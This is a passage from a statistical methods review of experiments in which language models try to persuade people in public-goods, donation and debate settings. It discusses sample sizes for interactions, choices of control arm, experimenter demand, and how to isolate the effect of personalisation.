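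The effect of −0.13 on contributions would be significant only if s, the standard deviation between groups under the same treatment, were less than about half a token, which is far below the assumed value. If s is 1.5, an experiment would need about 2,760 games per cell, or roughly 55,000 players across the four cells, to have 80% power to detect an effect of 0.08 on persuasiveness.

### Sample sizes for interactions

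The table shows that an interaction has twice the standard error of a main effect. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so an experiment needs four times as many participants to measure an interaction as precisely as a main effect (the fourfold rule).

The rule in Gelman's title requires a larger sample because it also assumes that the interaction is half as large as the main effect. In the same experiment, the interaction estimate is then half as large as the main effect estimate and its standard error is twice as large, so the ratio of estimate to standard error is a quarter as large. Matching the main effect's ratio takes 4² = 16 times the sample.

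Gelman (2023) shows how much depends on that assumption in a second post, *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*. In each of his examples, a treatment has an average effect of 20 across two groups of equal size.

| Effect in each group | Interaction | Sample needed, relative to the main effect |
|---|---|---|
| 15 and 25 | 10 | 16 times |
| 10 and 30 | 20 | 4 times |
| 0 and 40 | 40 | The same |

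*Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials* gives a similar calculation for medical trials. With a main effect of 0.3 standard deviations, detecting an interaction of 0.6 requires a total sample of 664 people, an interaction of 0.3 requires 2,656, and an interaction of 0.15 requires 10,624.

An experimenter who plans only for the main effect will therefore usually learn little about the interaction. Gelman calculates that if a study has 80% power for a main effect, it has only 10% power for an interaction half that size. In such a study, the interaction estimates that reach significance exaggerate the true interaction more than threefold on average, because only unusually large estimates are significant.

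Møller and colleagues' design would need a larger increase in sample size than Gelman's example, because direction had such a large effect. In raw tokens, the interaction is about 15% of the main effect of direction, so detecting it as reliably as the main effect would take about 180 times as many games.

Some researchers object that interactions are no harder to detect than main effects. The blog post *most multifactor intervetions have interactions* (2020) describes this as a statistical myth and traces it to a university web page meant to correct misconceptions about factorial designs. The page claims that power is the same for all regression coefficients of the same size if the analyst uses effect coding, which labels the two levels of each factor −1 and +1. This is true but easy to misread, because with those labels the coefficient for a main effect is half the effect, while the coefficient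 for an interaction is a quarter of the interaction. The two coefficients are therefore the same size only when the interaction is twice as large as the main effect, which is the case in the bottom row of Gelman's table.

Several of Gelman's readers reasonably objected to his assumption that interactions are half as large as main effects, which he defends as a useful starting point. The assumption suits treatments that work in much the same way on everyone, such as a drug that helps men somewhat more than women. Personalisation may be different, because a persuader with the right information about one type of player and useless information about another could have a large effect on the first and none on the second. A researcher who expects that pattern needs a smaller sample than the sixteenfold rule implies, but should state that expectation before seeing the data.

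### Significant in one arm but not in another

Møller and colleagues tested each arm against the control. A significant result for one arm and a nonsignificant result for another do not show that the two arms differ, as Gelman and Stern (2006) explain in *The Difference Between "Significant" and "Not Significant" is not Itself Statistically Significant*. *Banishing "Black/White Thinking"*, an article on teaching statistics, adapts their numbers to an invented trial of two drugs that help sick mice stay on a rotating rod. Drug A adds 25 seconds, with a standard error of 10, which is significant (p = 0.012). Drug B adds 10 seconds, with the same standard error, which is not significant (p = 0.32). The difference between the drugs is 15 seconds, with a standard error of √(10² + 10²), or about 14, so the data give almost no reason to think that drug A is better.

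The problem also arises when p-values are far from the usual cut-off of 0.05. Gelman (2019) points out in *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* that p-values of 0.2 and 0.005 from two identical experiments are compatible with the same true effect. They correspond to estimates 1.3 and 2.8 standard errors from zero, and the difference between the estimates is only about 1.1 times its own standard error.

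The two treatment arms in a persuasion experiment usually share a control. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a personalised model raised contributions by 0.70 tokens over the control and a generic one raised them by 0.45, each with a standard error of 0.30. The personalised model's effect is significant (p = 0.02) and the generic model's isn't (p = 0.13). Subtracting one effect from the other cancels the control average, so the difference of 0.25 is a simple effect and also has a standard error of 0.30. That difference is not significant (p is about 0.4).

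Two conclusions in Møller and colleagues' paper have this weakness. One is the personalised cooperative model's apparent success with individualistic players. To show that personalisation works better for them than for cooperative players, the researchers would need to test for an interaction, meaning a difference in its effect between the two classes.

The other conclusion is that the cooperative effects faded, because they were significant in the first round but not later. A direct test would estimate how much the advantage over the control changed between the first round and later rounds.

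The same mistake appears in well-known work with economic games. *Estimation for Better Inference in Neuroscience* discusses an experiment on whether the hormone oxytocin makes people more trusting. Oxytocin significantly increased the money players transferred in a game involving trust (p = 0.04 in a one-tailed test) but had no significant effect in a similar game involving only risk (p = 0.98). The researchers concluded that oxytocin specifically affects trust between people, without testing whether its effects in the two games differed.

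*Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences* looked at factorial studies of whether a treatment affected the sexes differently. Researchers tested the interaction in only 29% of these studies. In most of the others, they compared the conclusions for each sex, for example by noting that the p-value was below 0.05 in one sex but not in the other.

### Leaving the interaction out

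Many researchers go further and drop the interaction from their analysis. Muralidharan, Romero and Wüthrich (2025), in *Factorial Designs, Model Selection, and (Incorrect) Inference in Randomized Experiments*, examined the consequences in economics. They compare two regression models for an experiment with two treatments, T₁ and T₂, each equal to 1 for people who received it and 0 for people who did not:

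long model: outcome = β₀ + β₁T₁ + β₂T₂ + β₁₂T₁T₂ + error

short model: outcome = b₀ + b₁T₁ + b₂T₂ + error

In the long model, β₁ is the effect of the first treatment on people who did not receive the second. Muralidharan and colleagues call it a main effect, but in Yates's terms it is a simple effect. The short model has no interaction term, and its coefficient mixes two effects:

b₁ = β₁ + β₁₂ × (share of people who received T₂)

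If the interaction is zero, the two models estimate the same effect, and the short one is more precise. If it isn't zero, b₁ depends on how many people the experimenters assigned to the second treatment.

Muralidharan and colleagues found 27 factorial field experiments published in five leading economics journals between 2007 and 2017. In 19 of these, the main analysis left out at least one interaction. They reanalysed the 15 of those 19 with available data, including every interaction. Estimates changed by a median of 96%, and about a quarter changed sign. Of the 55 results that had been significant at the 5% level, 29 no longer were.

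Some of that loss of significance would have occurred even where the original conclusions were right, because in a balanced two-by-two design β₁ uses only half the data and has a standard error about 1.4 times that of b₁. A result that loses significance in the long model is therefore uncertain but not necessarily wrong. The changes of sign are harder to dismiss, although very small effects can change sign by chance.

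A common compromise is to test the interaction first and drop it if it isn't significant. Muralidharan and colleagues advise against this because experiments rarely have enough power to detect an interaction, so researchers will nearly always drop it, even when it is large enough to distort the results. They also estimate that detecting an interaction half the size of a main effect takes eight times the sample, rather than sixteen. The two figures are consistent because their main effect is a simple effect, whose variance is already twice that of an effect averaged over both levels of the other factor.

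In the collective-risk experiment, the effect of personalisation on movement in the intended direction is −0.05 for the cooperative model and +0.21 for the selfish one. The main effect, b₁, is 0.08, which weights the two equally because the researchers ran about as many selfish games as cooperative ones. If 90% of persuasive models argued for cooperation, the weighted average would be about −0.02, so personalisation would slightly reduce movement in the intended direction overall, even though both models worked exactly as before.

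Møller and colleagues avoided this problem in their regressions by fitting separate models for the cooperative and selfish arms, which lets the effect of personalisation differ between them. But separate models don't estimate the difference between those effects, so they don't test the interaction.

Averaging over a factor can be reasonable when its levels are variants of the same treatment, such as the five wordings of the static message, and nobody needs a separate estimate for each. It makes less sense for cooperative and selfish persuasion, which have opposite aims and are each of interest separately.

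Muralidharan and colleagues suggest that researchers who care mainly about individual treatments should leave the combined cell empty and assign more participants to the other cells. Similarly, a team that wanted to know only whether personalisation helps a cooperative model could drop the selfish arms. Splitting the same 204 games between two cooperative cells would reduce the standard error of that comparison from 0.30 to 0.21 tokens, but the team would learn nothing about selfish persuasion.

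### The missing static messages

In Møller and colleagues' experiment, the four AI arms form a complete two-by-two factorial design, but the experiment as a whole is not a complete factorial. The persuasive messages varied in three ways: static or interactive, generic or personalised, and cooperative or selfish. All the combinations would make eight cells. The researchers ran all four interactive cells but only one static cell, the generic cooperative message.

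Players gave 6.35 tokens after reading the static cooperative message and 6.62 after chatting with the generic cooperative model. The difference of 0.27 tokens has a standard error of about 0.30, so it could be due to chance. There is no corresponding comparison for selfish persuasion, so the design cannot estimate a main effect of interactivity or test whether conversation matters more for cooperative or selfish persuasion.

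This gap affects how to read the experiment's most worrying result, that the selfish chat moved players much further than the cooperative chat did. A model in conversation might be especially good at encouraging selfishness, or any argument for giving less might have worked, including a few fixed sentences. If a static selfish message had left contributions at 6.25, most of the selfish model's effect would have come from the conversation, but if it had lowered them to 5.62, the conversation would have added nothing.

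Analysts sometimes fill in an empty cell by assuming that there is no interaction, but the estimate depends on how they code the outcome. If they use raw tokens, they assume that a chat produces contributions 0.27 higher than a static message, whether the persuasion is cooperative or selfish. The missing average for the selfish static message is then 5.62 − 0.27 = 5.35, so that message would encourage selfishness more than the selfish model did. If they instead use movement in the intended direction, they assume that a chat adds 0.27 tokens of that movement. The missing average is then 5.62 + 0.27 = 5.89, and the selfish model would be more persuasive than the static message. The two estimates differ by 0.54 tokens, which is more than the generic cooperative model's advantage over the control.

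## What does each comparison condition hold constant?

Persuasion is only one possible cause of the 0.32-token difference between the generic cooperative arm and the control in Møller and colleagues' experiment. Players in that arm also stated a pledge, spent longer on the decision, received attention from a model and had a chance to change their minds.

Experimenters can separate these influences with control arms that include only some of them. Each row of the table gives one arm's average minus another's.

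| Subtraction | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Second chance to decide, without a message − single decision | Pledging, waiting and revising |
| Static message − second chance | Reading an argument |
| Neutral chat − second chance | Talking to a model about the decision |
| Persuasive chat − neutral chat | The model's attempt to persuade |
| Persuasive chat − static message | Conversation, if both contain the same arguments |
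| Chat with a model − chat with a person | The source, if both say similar things |

The steps from a single decision to a persuasive chat add up:

persuasive chat − single decision = (persuasive chat − neutral chat) + (neutral chat − second chance) + (second chance − single decision).

Møller and colleagues measured only the total effect, and some of its parts may be negative. For example, if pledging and revising lowered contributions by 0.20 tokens and neutral conversation had no effect, then the attempt to persuade raised them by 0.52 tokens.

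A control with no intervention is still right for some practical questions. A company that wants to add a persuasive assistant and a confirmation screen to its app should compare the whole package with the app as it is. The other controls help researchers find out which part of the package matters.

### Deciding once and deciding twice

The chat gave players at least 30 extra seconds to think, which might change contributions without any persuasion. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026) describes the "social heuristics hypothesis" that cooperation is often an automatic habit carried over from daily life. If so, a player who stops to think may give less than she first intended. But she may also realise how likely the flood is and give more. Møller and colleagues' experiment can't show which happened, because no arm gave players a second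 decision without a message.

The static-message arm is the closest control for the second decision, because its players also decided twice. They gave 0.05 tokens more than control players, which is the combined effect of the message and the second decision. Either both effects were small or they worked in opposite directions. Comparing the generic cooperative chat with the static message instead of the control rules out the second decision as an explanation and reduces the estimated effect of the chat from 0.32 to 0.27 tokens.

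The missing arm could also change how persuasive the selfish model looks compared with the cooperative one. The two cooperative arms average about 6.60 tokens and the two selfish arms about 5.52, so their midpoint is 6.06. If a second decision without a message lowered contributions from the control average of 6.30 to 6.06, the two kinds of persuasion would have been equally strong. An extra arm of about 50 groups, in which players pledged, waited 30 seconds and then confirmed or changed their pledge, would have provided the right baseline, though measuring a shift of a quarter of a token precisely would require more groups.

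Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, left a similar gap in an experiment on donations. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some stated a non-binding preference, then discussed it with ChatGPT or another participant before deciding. The control group decided straight away, without stating a preference.

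| Adviser | Average donation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | £25.80 | £21.90 to £29.70 |
| Another participant | £28.30 | £24.50 to £32.20 |
| None | £30.40 | £26.20 to £34.50 |

None of the differences was significant. The final sample of 572 people included the advisers, and the published tests imply that only 423 people made a donation decision.

These figures are not enough to establish Maier and colleagues' conclusion that neither kind of advice changed behaviour. People who talked to the model gave £4.60 less than those who received no advice. A 95% confidence interval calculated from the published test runs from £10.30 less to £1.10 more, so the model may have had no effect or reduced donations by as much as a third. The paper's Bayesian analysis found only weak evidence for no difference between these two groups.

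The first preference was closely related to the final donation, accounting for about 69% of the variation not explained by the type of adviser (calculated from the published test). People may have already known what they wanted to give. Alternatively, naming an amount may have made them reluctant to change it, in which case asking for a preference would have weakened the effect of the advice. Adding an arm in which people talked to an adviser without first stating a preference could help distinguish these explanations.

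### The first pledge as a baseline

A study that measures how much each player changes her pledge within a round may still need a control arm. Each player serves as her own comparison, but after the first round she knows that a chat will follow and that her pledge does not bind her, which could affect what she pledges before the chat.

Suppose a player would give 6 tokens without a chat. She has learned that the cooperative model usually asks for one more token than she pledges, so she pledges 5 and then agrees to give 6. Her contribution appears to rise by one token, although the conversation had no effect on what she gave. The measure can also miss real persuasion. If the first conversation convinces her to give 7 tokens from then on, she will pledge 7 in the second round and leave it unchanged after the chat.

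Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, found that people can react to a conversation before it begins. He had to tell participants in one arm that they would discuss immigration live with another person. Before any discussion, these participants differed from those in the other arms in their feelings toward people who disagreed with them, in how similar they thought those people's moral values were to their own, and in their willingness to compromise. Their opinions on immigration did not differ. Expecting a chat can therefore change some answers but not others, and it isn't clear whether it would change a pledge of tokens.

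Researchers could reduce the problem by holding the chat in randomly chosen rounds and not announcing which. Players would then make every pledge with the same expectations, and comparing final contributions in rounds with and without a chat would show the chat's immediate effect. Earlier chats could still influence later rounds, so this design would probably understate the total effect.

### What a neutral chat should contain

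Giving players a second chance to decide doesn't require them to explain their reasons or respond to anyone. A neutral chat adds conversation without persuasion, but researchers must choose its topic. Players don't think about the game during a chat about holidays, while a chat that explains the rules may change contributions by correcting mistakes.

Walter used a neutral chat as the comparison condition in the first of his two experiments, with 811 Americans who favored or opposed more support for Ukraine. They rated their opinion on a seven-point scale before and after talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o for up to six minutes. In one arm, the model used arguments Walter had supplied to try to move them toward the midpoint of the scale. In the other, it discussed the same subject without trying to moderate their views. The persuasive chat moved people 0.39 points closer to the midpoint than the neutral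 chat did, with a standard error of 0.07.

Walter argues that a waiting period or a chat about something else would have been a worse control. The comparison would then have mixed the effect of the arguments with the effect of thinking about the war.

His control prompt, however, told the model to avoid changing people's opinions, to make them feel validated, and to have them "leave the conversation with stronger confidence in their chosen stance". The 0.39 points may therefore partly reflect the control chat keeping people from changing their opinions. The gap between liberals and conservatives in that arm did not change, so there was no sign that the chat pushed them further apart, but it may have stopped some people from moderating their views as they discussed the subject. Participants also enjoyed the control chat more and trusted the model more in it, so the two chats differed in agreeableness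 as well as in persuasion.

Giving a model no goal does not make it neutral. Maier and colleagues' prompt only described the donation decision and asked the model to stay on topic. The model still named an amount in 64% of conversations, and its average suggestion of £36.70 was higher than the average donation in any arm. It also explicitly or implicitly approved of the participant's plan in 87% of conversations. But when the researchers asked it directly, without a conversation, how to divide the money, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts.

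For a collective-risk game, a better neutral model might answer players' factual questions about the rules and ask them to explain their pledges, with an instruction never to recommend an amount. Researchers would need to read the transcripts to check that it followed the instruction. They could also use a model that offers information freely, like the assistants in earlier studies of cooperation. One such study, *Norms in Conflict* (2026) by Qiao, Tabarrok and colleagues, tried to fill gaps in players' knowledge. Møller and colleagues place it among studies in which AI did little or nothing to increase cooperation. But an assistant that had little effect in one game may have a larger effect in another, so researchers would still need to compare the neutral chat with a condition in which players only get a second chance to decide.

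### Separating conversation from its arguments

A static-message condition can show whether a conversation persuades people more than its arguments would alone. White, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing effective charitable giving with personalized LLM conversations*, had 1,952 people divide $1 between their favourite charity and the Against Malaria Foundation. A personalised persuasive conversation raised donations to the foundation by 46.6% compared with a control conversation. A static persuasive message written by a language model raised them by 28.7%.

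The 46.6% figure is fairly easy to interpret because the control group also talked to a model. The 28.7% figure is harder to interpret because people who read the static message had no conversation. If talking to a model raises or lowers donations by itself, the 28.7% figure includes part of that effect.

People in the persuasive conversation gave about 14% more to the foundation than people who read the static message, based on the published percentages. We can't tell from this design how much of the difference came from conversation and how much from personalisation.

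White and colleagues' model succeeded, while Maier and colleagues' experiment, which used the same charity, found no clear effect. The persuasive goal of White and colleagues' model is only one possible reason for the different results, because the two experiments also asked people to make different choices. White and colleagues asked people to move money from one charity to another, which cost them nothing, whereas Maier and colleagues asked people to give up money they could have kept, which is much closer to a public-goods game.

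Walter's second experiment controlled the arguments more tightly by using the same list in three conditions meant to moderate people's views on immigration. One group read the list, another talked to a model that had it, and the third talked to a person who could use it. Opinions moved significantly closer to the midpoint after the text (p < 0.001) and the AI chat (p = 0.016), but not after the human chat (p = 0.143). None of the differences between the groups was significant, so the experiment provides no evidence that conversation worked better than a written list.

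The experiment had no untreated group, so it is less clear how much any of the three changed people's opinions. Walter excluded everyone who started at the midpoint. Some remaining participants would have answered slightly differently the second time by chance, and those who started one point from the midpoint could move onto it, with no one starting there who could move away and offset them. The average distance from the midpoint might therefore have fallen even if nobody had read or discussed anything. Walter included a control group in his first experiment because, as he warns, opinions can change at random between two questions.

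In Møller and colleagues' experiment, the static and AI arms did not share a list of arguments. A fair test of the effect of conversation would show some players a fixed text made from arguments the model had used with other players.

The request might also matter more than the arguments. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, found that people followed advice on a moral dilemma no more readily when it came with reasons, whether the researchers attributed it to a chatbot or to a moral adviser. Møller and colleagues' models usually suggested a specific change, and some players may have responded mainly to the number. A message that recommended an amount without reasons would show how much of the effect depends on the arguments.

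### When the conversation takes place

Møller and colleagues' model chatted with players in every round, so its effect in the fourth round could come from that round's chat or the three before it. An arm with a chat only in the first round would help separate the two. It would also remove the second decision from later rounds, so players in those rounds would follow the same steps as the control group.

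Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, used such a design with a different game. Participants in a laboratory played seven repeated prisoners' dilemmas for money, most of them against OpenAI's GPT-5.2. After each round, the game had an 80% chance of continuing with the same partner. Some participants never talked to the model, some talked to it before the first round of each game, and others talked to it before every round.

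| Chat with the AI partner | Rounds in which participants cooperated |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Before the first round only | 84% |
| Before every round | 85% |

One conversation was enough to produce nearly the whole effect. Anwar and Georgalos suggest this is because the model was so predictable. It cooperated in the first round of at least 90% of games and rarely defected first, so later conversations had little lost cooperation to restore.

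One conversation with an adviser might not be enough, however. The model was the other player in this game, so participants could use its promise to cooperate to predict its next move. An adviser in a collective-risk game makes no contribution, so it has none to promise. If it tells a player that the group will succeed, she finds out at the end of the round whether it was right, and may trust it less if it was wrong.

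The three conditions also differed in chat length and location. Participants who chatted once per game had 180 seconds, while those who chatted before every round had 120 seconds each time. The researchers ran both of these conditions in Lancaster, but ran the condition without chat in Birmingham because they had run out of participants in Lancaster. A difference between two groups of British students is unlikely to explain an increase as large as 35 percentage points. Still, the comparison between one chat and many is cleaner because both conditions were run in the same laboratory.

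Møller and colleagues cite an earlier version of this paper as evidence that AI may do little to increase cooperation. The later results are inconsistent with that claim, at least for a model that takes part in the game.

### Human advisers and labels

Model and human advisers usually give different advice, so comparing them doesn't isolate whether people respond differently to advice because it comes from a machine. Maier and colleagues' human advisers wrote an average of 65 words per conversation, against 525 for the model. They named an amount half as often and gave reasons much less often. Participants rated the model's advice about 0.9 standard deviations more convincing, but donated no more after hearing it.

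Only 64% of participants with a human adviser believed they had talked to a person, even though Maier and colleagues had promised that the study involved no deception. The donation results were similar among those who did.

Walter's human persuaders differed from the model in other ways. Each was a participant from the opposite side of the immigration debate and could earn an extra $1 for changing the other person's opinion. The people they talked to knew that their partner disagreed with them. The comparison can show whether paid opponents are more persuasive than a chatbot, but not whether the same words are more persuasive when they come from a person.

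Babin and Chauhan (2026) report in *Chatbot or Humanaut?* that human and AI advice both increased cooperation, but human advice increased it more. They found, among other results, a 19% increase in contributions to a public-goods game and an 8% increase in giving in a dictator game, in which one player decides how much to share with another. The advice was a written text, with no conversation. According to the questionnaire in an earlier version of the paper (Babin and Chauhan, 2024), the human texts came from people who had just played the game.

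That questionnaire also shows that players in at least one treatment chose their own source of advice instead of being randomly assigned one. People who prefer to hear from another player may already be more cooperative than people who prefer a chatbot, which could explain a difference in their contributions. Human advice also referred more to norms, while AI advice focused more on risk and strategy. Even with random assignment, a difference in contributions could come from these themes rather than from whether a person or an AI wrote the advice.

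To isolate the effect of labeling a player as human or AI, researchers must keep everything else the same. Mutzner and colleagues did this in a public-goods game with three people and one simple computer program per group. They told some groups that the fourth player was human and others that it was an AI. They tested each label with three strategies for the program: giving everything, matching the group's previous average, and giving nothing.

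The label made no significant difference to the 236 participants' contributions. Mutzner and colleagues also ran an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out any effect larger than a chosen size, and ruled out an effect of more than 5 tokens out of 100 in either direction. This is better evidence for a negligible effect than a nonsignificant difference alone, although they had not planned the test in advance. But the test is not precise enough to rule out effects of the size that matter in persuasion experiments. The same share of a 10-token budget is half a token, which is more than the cooperative models' effect relative to the control in the collective-risk game.

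The program in this study sent players no messages, and players saw only the group's total, so they had little reason to care which contribution came from a machine. The label may matter more for an adviser that talks to each player directly.

Keeping the behaviour constant also required deception, since the "human" fourth player did not exist. In the final survey, 44 participants (18.6%) said they had doubted the description of their group, but excluding them did not change the main results. A study of static messages could avoid lying by telling half the players that an AI wrote the text and telling the other half nothing about its author. This would measure the effect of disclosing AI authorship rather than the effect of believing that a person wrote the text. Researchers could similarly test disclosure of the model's goal by telling only some players that the assistant has instructions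 to change their contribution.

### Experimenter demand

Participants often try to work out what the researchers want, and some will go along with it. Economists call this experimenter demand. If a player pledges 6 tokens, hears the researchers' assistant argue for 7 and can then change her pledge, she can easily guess what they hope she will do, and giving one more token costs her at most five cents.

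Demand effects would exaggerate the effects of both cooperative and selfish persuasion, because in each case players would guess that the researchers want them to follow the model's advice. Using a neutral chat as the comparison removes only part of this problem. It gives players the same attention and the same sense of being watched, but it doesn't suggest that they should give more or less, so the difference between a persuasive and a neutral chat still includes the effect of any wish to please the researchers.

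A demand test can put an upper limit on that part. The researchers add two arms without persuasion, telling players in one that they expect people in this group to give more, and in the other that they expect them to give less. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first statement raises contributions by 0.10 tokens compared with an otherwise identical arm without it. If the hint in a persuasive chat is no stronger than this open statement, demand explains at most 0.10 of the cooperative model's 0.32-token effect, and at least 0.22 would need another explanation.

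That assumption may fail because the model can repeat its request and answer objections during a chat, while the statement appears only once. The test also needs a large sample. With about 50 groups per arm and the between-group variation assumed earlier, the demand estimate would again have a standard error of about 0.30 tokens, almost as large as the effect it was meant to check.

A wish to please the adviser differs from a wish to please the researchers because it could also influence people outside an experiment. Maier and colleagues asked participants how much they had wanted to be "a good person in the eyes of my advisor". Asking this in a persuasion experiment could help show how the model changes people's behaviour, but it would not measure their wish to please the researchers.

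Walter dealt with demand effects by hiding the connection between his first experiment and a later survey, so that people who did not recognise the study had no reason to repeat an answer just to please him. About a month after the experiment, he contacted the same people under another researcher's name, with a different page design and unrelated extra questions. About 70% took part, and the persuasive chat's effect on their opinions was still significant.

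Møller and colleagues could have invited their players to another collective-risk game in the same way a month later, with no assistant. Lower contributions from players given the selfish model would be hard to explain as a demand effect. The method would be less useful for the cooperative model, whose effect was no longer significant after the first few rounds. If the follow-up game also showed no effect, the researchers would still not know whether the model had briefly persuaded players or the players had been trying to please them.

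## How can the effect of personalisation be isolated?

A language model can adapt to a person in at least four ways. It can respond to what she writes, refer to her earlier choices, use information about her traits, or follow instructions about which arguments suit people with those traits. Researchers call all four "personalisation", so two experiments on it may have changed different things.

### What the collective-risk experiment changed

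In the experiment by Møller and colleagues, even the generic model adapted to players in the first two ways.

| Information the model used | Static message | Generic AI | Personalised AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The player's replies | No | Yes | Yes |
| Her pledge and past contributions | No | Yes | Yes |
| Her SVO class | No | No | Yes |
| Arguments chosen for that class | No | No | Yes |

Comparing the generic model with the personalised one therefore measures the joint effect of knowing a player's SVO class and having arguments matched to it. The tests that Møller and colleagues ran against the control instead measure the combined effect of all four kinds of adaptation and everything else a chat involves.

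A player's replies and past choices can reveal much of what the SVO test measures. One player complained to the model that people had given much less in the last round, and added, "I'll stick with 5 and hope the others do what they should". A generic model can use this as evidence that she cares about fairness and watches what the others do, which may be more useful than the label "cooperative". In the first round the model has only her pledge and whatever she writes, but by the fifth it also has four earlier decisions and four conversations.

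Knowing a player's SVO class should therefore help most in the first round, which is when the personalised cooperative model seemed to do better than the generic one. This supports the idea only weakly, because the effects of both cooperative models were less clear in later rounds, so a difference between them would have been harder to see.

The personalised model's prompt also listed seven suggestions for persuading a cooperative or individualistic player, while the generic cooperative model's prompt had almost none. Any list of sensible arguments might have helped, whether or not it suited the player. A fairer comparison would give the generic model a list of the same length that didn't depend on the player's class. Two more arms could separate the effect of knowing the class from the effect of the suggestions. In one, the model would be told the player's class but given no suggestions,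 and in the other it would be given the suggestions but not the class.

### Players without a class

For players who fit no SVO class, the personalised model had only the mixed strategy. The generic model could also try several approaches, so the two arms hardly differed for these players.

Including them makes the effect of a known SVO class look smaller. If a share u of players has no class, and the mixed strategy works as well as the generic prompt, then

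measured effect = (1 − u) × effect among classified players.

At the 16.8% rate that Liu and colleagues found, a true effect of 0.30 tokens would appear as 0.25. Detecting the smaller effect with the same power would take about 44% more games.

Wrong classifications reduce the measured effect further. As a hypothetical example, 15% of classified players might receive arguments meant for the other class, and these arguments might do as much harm as the right ones do good. The measured effect would then be 0.832 × (0.85 − 0.15), or 58% of the true effect, and the necessary sample would nearly triple.

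Everyone took the SVO test before the game, so an analyst can drop the unclassified players from both the generic and personalised arms and still have a randomised comparison, without running a new experiment. This works best for the first round, before players have seen a group total that includes the dropped players' contributions. Reducing wrong classifications requires a more reliable test, such as the Slider Measure.

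### Matched, missing and mismatched profiles

Even if every participant is classified correctly, a personalised model may do better than a generic one for reasons unrelated to how well its prompt fits the participant. To isolate the effect of fit, researchers need an arm in which the model receives another person's profile and treats it as the participant's own. The prompt is then equally long and contains the same kind of advice, but for someone else.

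The benefit of a correct profile has two parts:

matched − none = (matched − mismatched) + (mismatched − none).

The difference in outcomes between matched and mismatched profiles measures the effect of the profile fitting the person. The difference between a mismatched profile and no profile combines any benefit of the extra text with any harm from describing the person wrongly.

| Persuasion in the three arms | Interpretation |
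|---|---|
| Matched is strongest, and the other two are equal | The right profile helps, and a wrong one does no harm |
| Matched and none are equal, and mismatched is weaker | A wrong profile does harm, but the right one adds nothing |
| Matched and mismatched are equal, and none is weaker | The extra text helps, whoever it describes |

Researchers also have to decide how wrong the mismatched profile should be. They could give each participant the profile of another participant chosen at random, but with only a few classes, many of these profiles would be correct by chance. If 60% of players are cooperative and 40% individualistic, a random swap gives 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of them their own class. Always using the opposite class avoids this, but it tests a worse error than most real systems would make.

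### Donation appeals with the wrong profile

In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) compared matched, generic and mismatched messages in two preregistered online experiments, with 658 and 642 American participants. Each participant read six short social media posts asking for donations to six real cancer research charities. Participants each had a ten-cent bonus to keep or divide among the charities, and they also rated how persuasive each post was and marked it "Like", "Neutral" or "Dislike".

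In a study by Caffier and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 wrote three of the six posts and people wrote the other three. Each set had one matched, one generic and one mismatched post. The researchers grouped participants by age, gender, politics and religiosity, and asked the writers to tailor the matched posts to those groups. For the mismatched posts, they reversed the participant's profile, so an older, religious, right-leaning man read a post meant for young, non-religious, left-leaning women.

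The posts could not respond to readers or refer to their past choices, so this design isolates the effect of information about traits. GPT-4.5 received the same instructions for the generic posts, except that they did not mention the audience. The next table gives averages from the second experiment.

| Outcome | Matched | Generic | Mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the bonus given per post, all writers | 13.7% | 11.1% | 11.0% |
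| Persuasiveness of GPT-4.5's posts (1 to 7) | 4.93 | 4.94 | 4.55 |
| Persuasiveness of human posts (1 to 7) | 4.53 | 4.40 | 4.44 |
| Reaction to GPT-4.5's posts (−1 dislike, 1 like) | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.46 |

In this experiment, matched posts raised significantly more money than generic ones (p = 0.010) and mismatched ones (p = 0.007). They raised about a quarter of a cent more per post than generic ones. In the first experiment, matched posts did not raise significantly more than generic ones.

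Caffier and colleagues conclude that mismatched personalisation may make a message less effective than a generic one. The best evidence for this is that, in both experiments, readers found GPT-4.5's mismatched posts less persuasive than its generic ones and liked them less. Its matched posts did no better than the generic ones on either measure.

The donation results give much less evidence that posts tailored to the wrong profile do worse than generic ones. GPT-4.5's mismatched posts did not raise significantly less than its generic posts in either experiment (p = 0.446 and p = 0.893).

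Caffier and colleagues suggest that personalisation worked better in the second experiment because the human writers were writing for people like themselves. The first experiment used 16 writers trained in behavioural science, while the second used 164 members of the public, who wrote for their own demographic group and competed for $10 prizes. This could explain a change in the results for human posts. But the second experiment reused GPT-4.5's posts from the first, and the p-value comparing its matched posts with its generic ones also fell, from 0.765 to 0.059. Chance or a difference between the two groups of participants is a more likely explanation for that change.

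The six posts also appeared on one page and competed for the same ten cents. A matched post could therefore take money from the other posts without making anyone more generous. Seeing the posts together may also have made a mismatched post stand out more than it would have alone. In a collective-risk game, researchers could avoid both problems by giving each player only one kind of profile throughout.

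### GPT-4 as a debate opponent

Møller and colleagues cite two earlier studies as evidence that personalisation makes language models more persuasive. In the first, *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) found that messages ChatGPT had tailored to traits such as personality and political orientation could change people's attitudes and intentions. The second is a debate experiment. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) published its final results in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*.

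Salvi and colleagues assigned 900 Americans to 12 conditions in a 2 × 2 × 3 factorial design. Each participant's opponent was either GPT-4 or another person, and either did or did not receive the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The topic was one on which people tended to have weak, moderate or strong opinions.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant a side to argue, and the debate lasted about ten minutes. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. The table shows how each type of opponent changed the odds that a participant would end with a higher level of agreement with the opponent's side, relative to a human opponent without data.

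| Opponent | Change in the odds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
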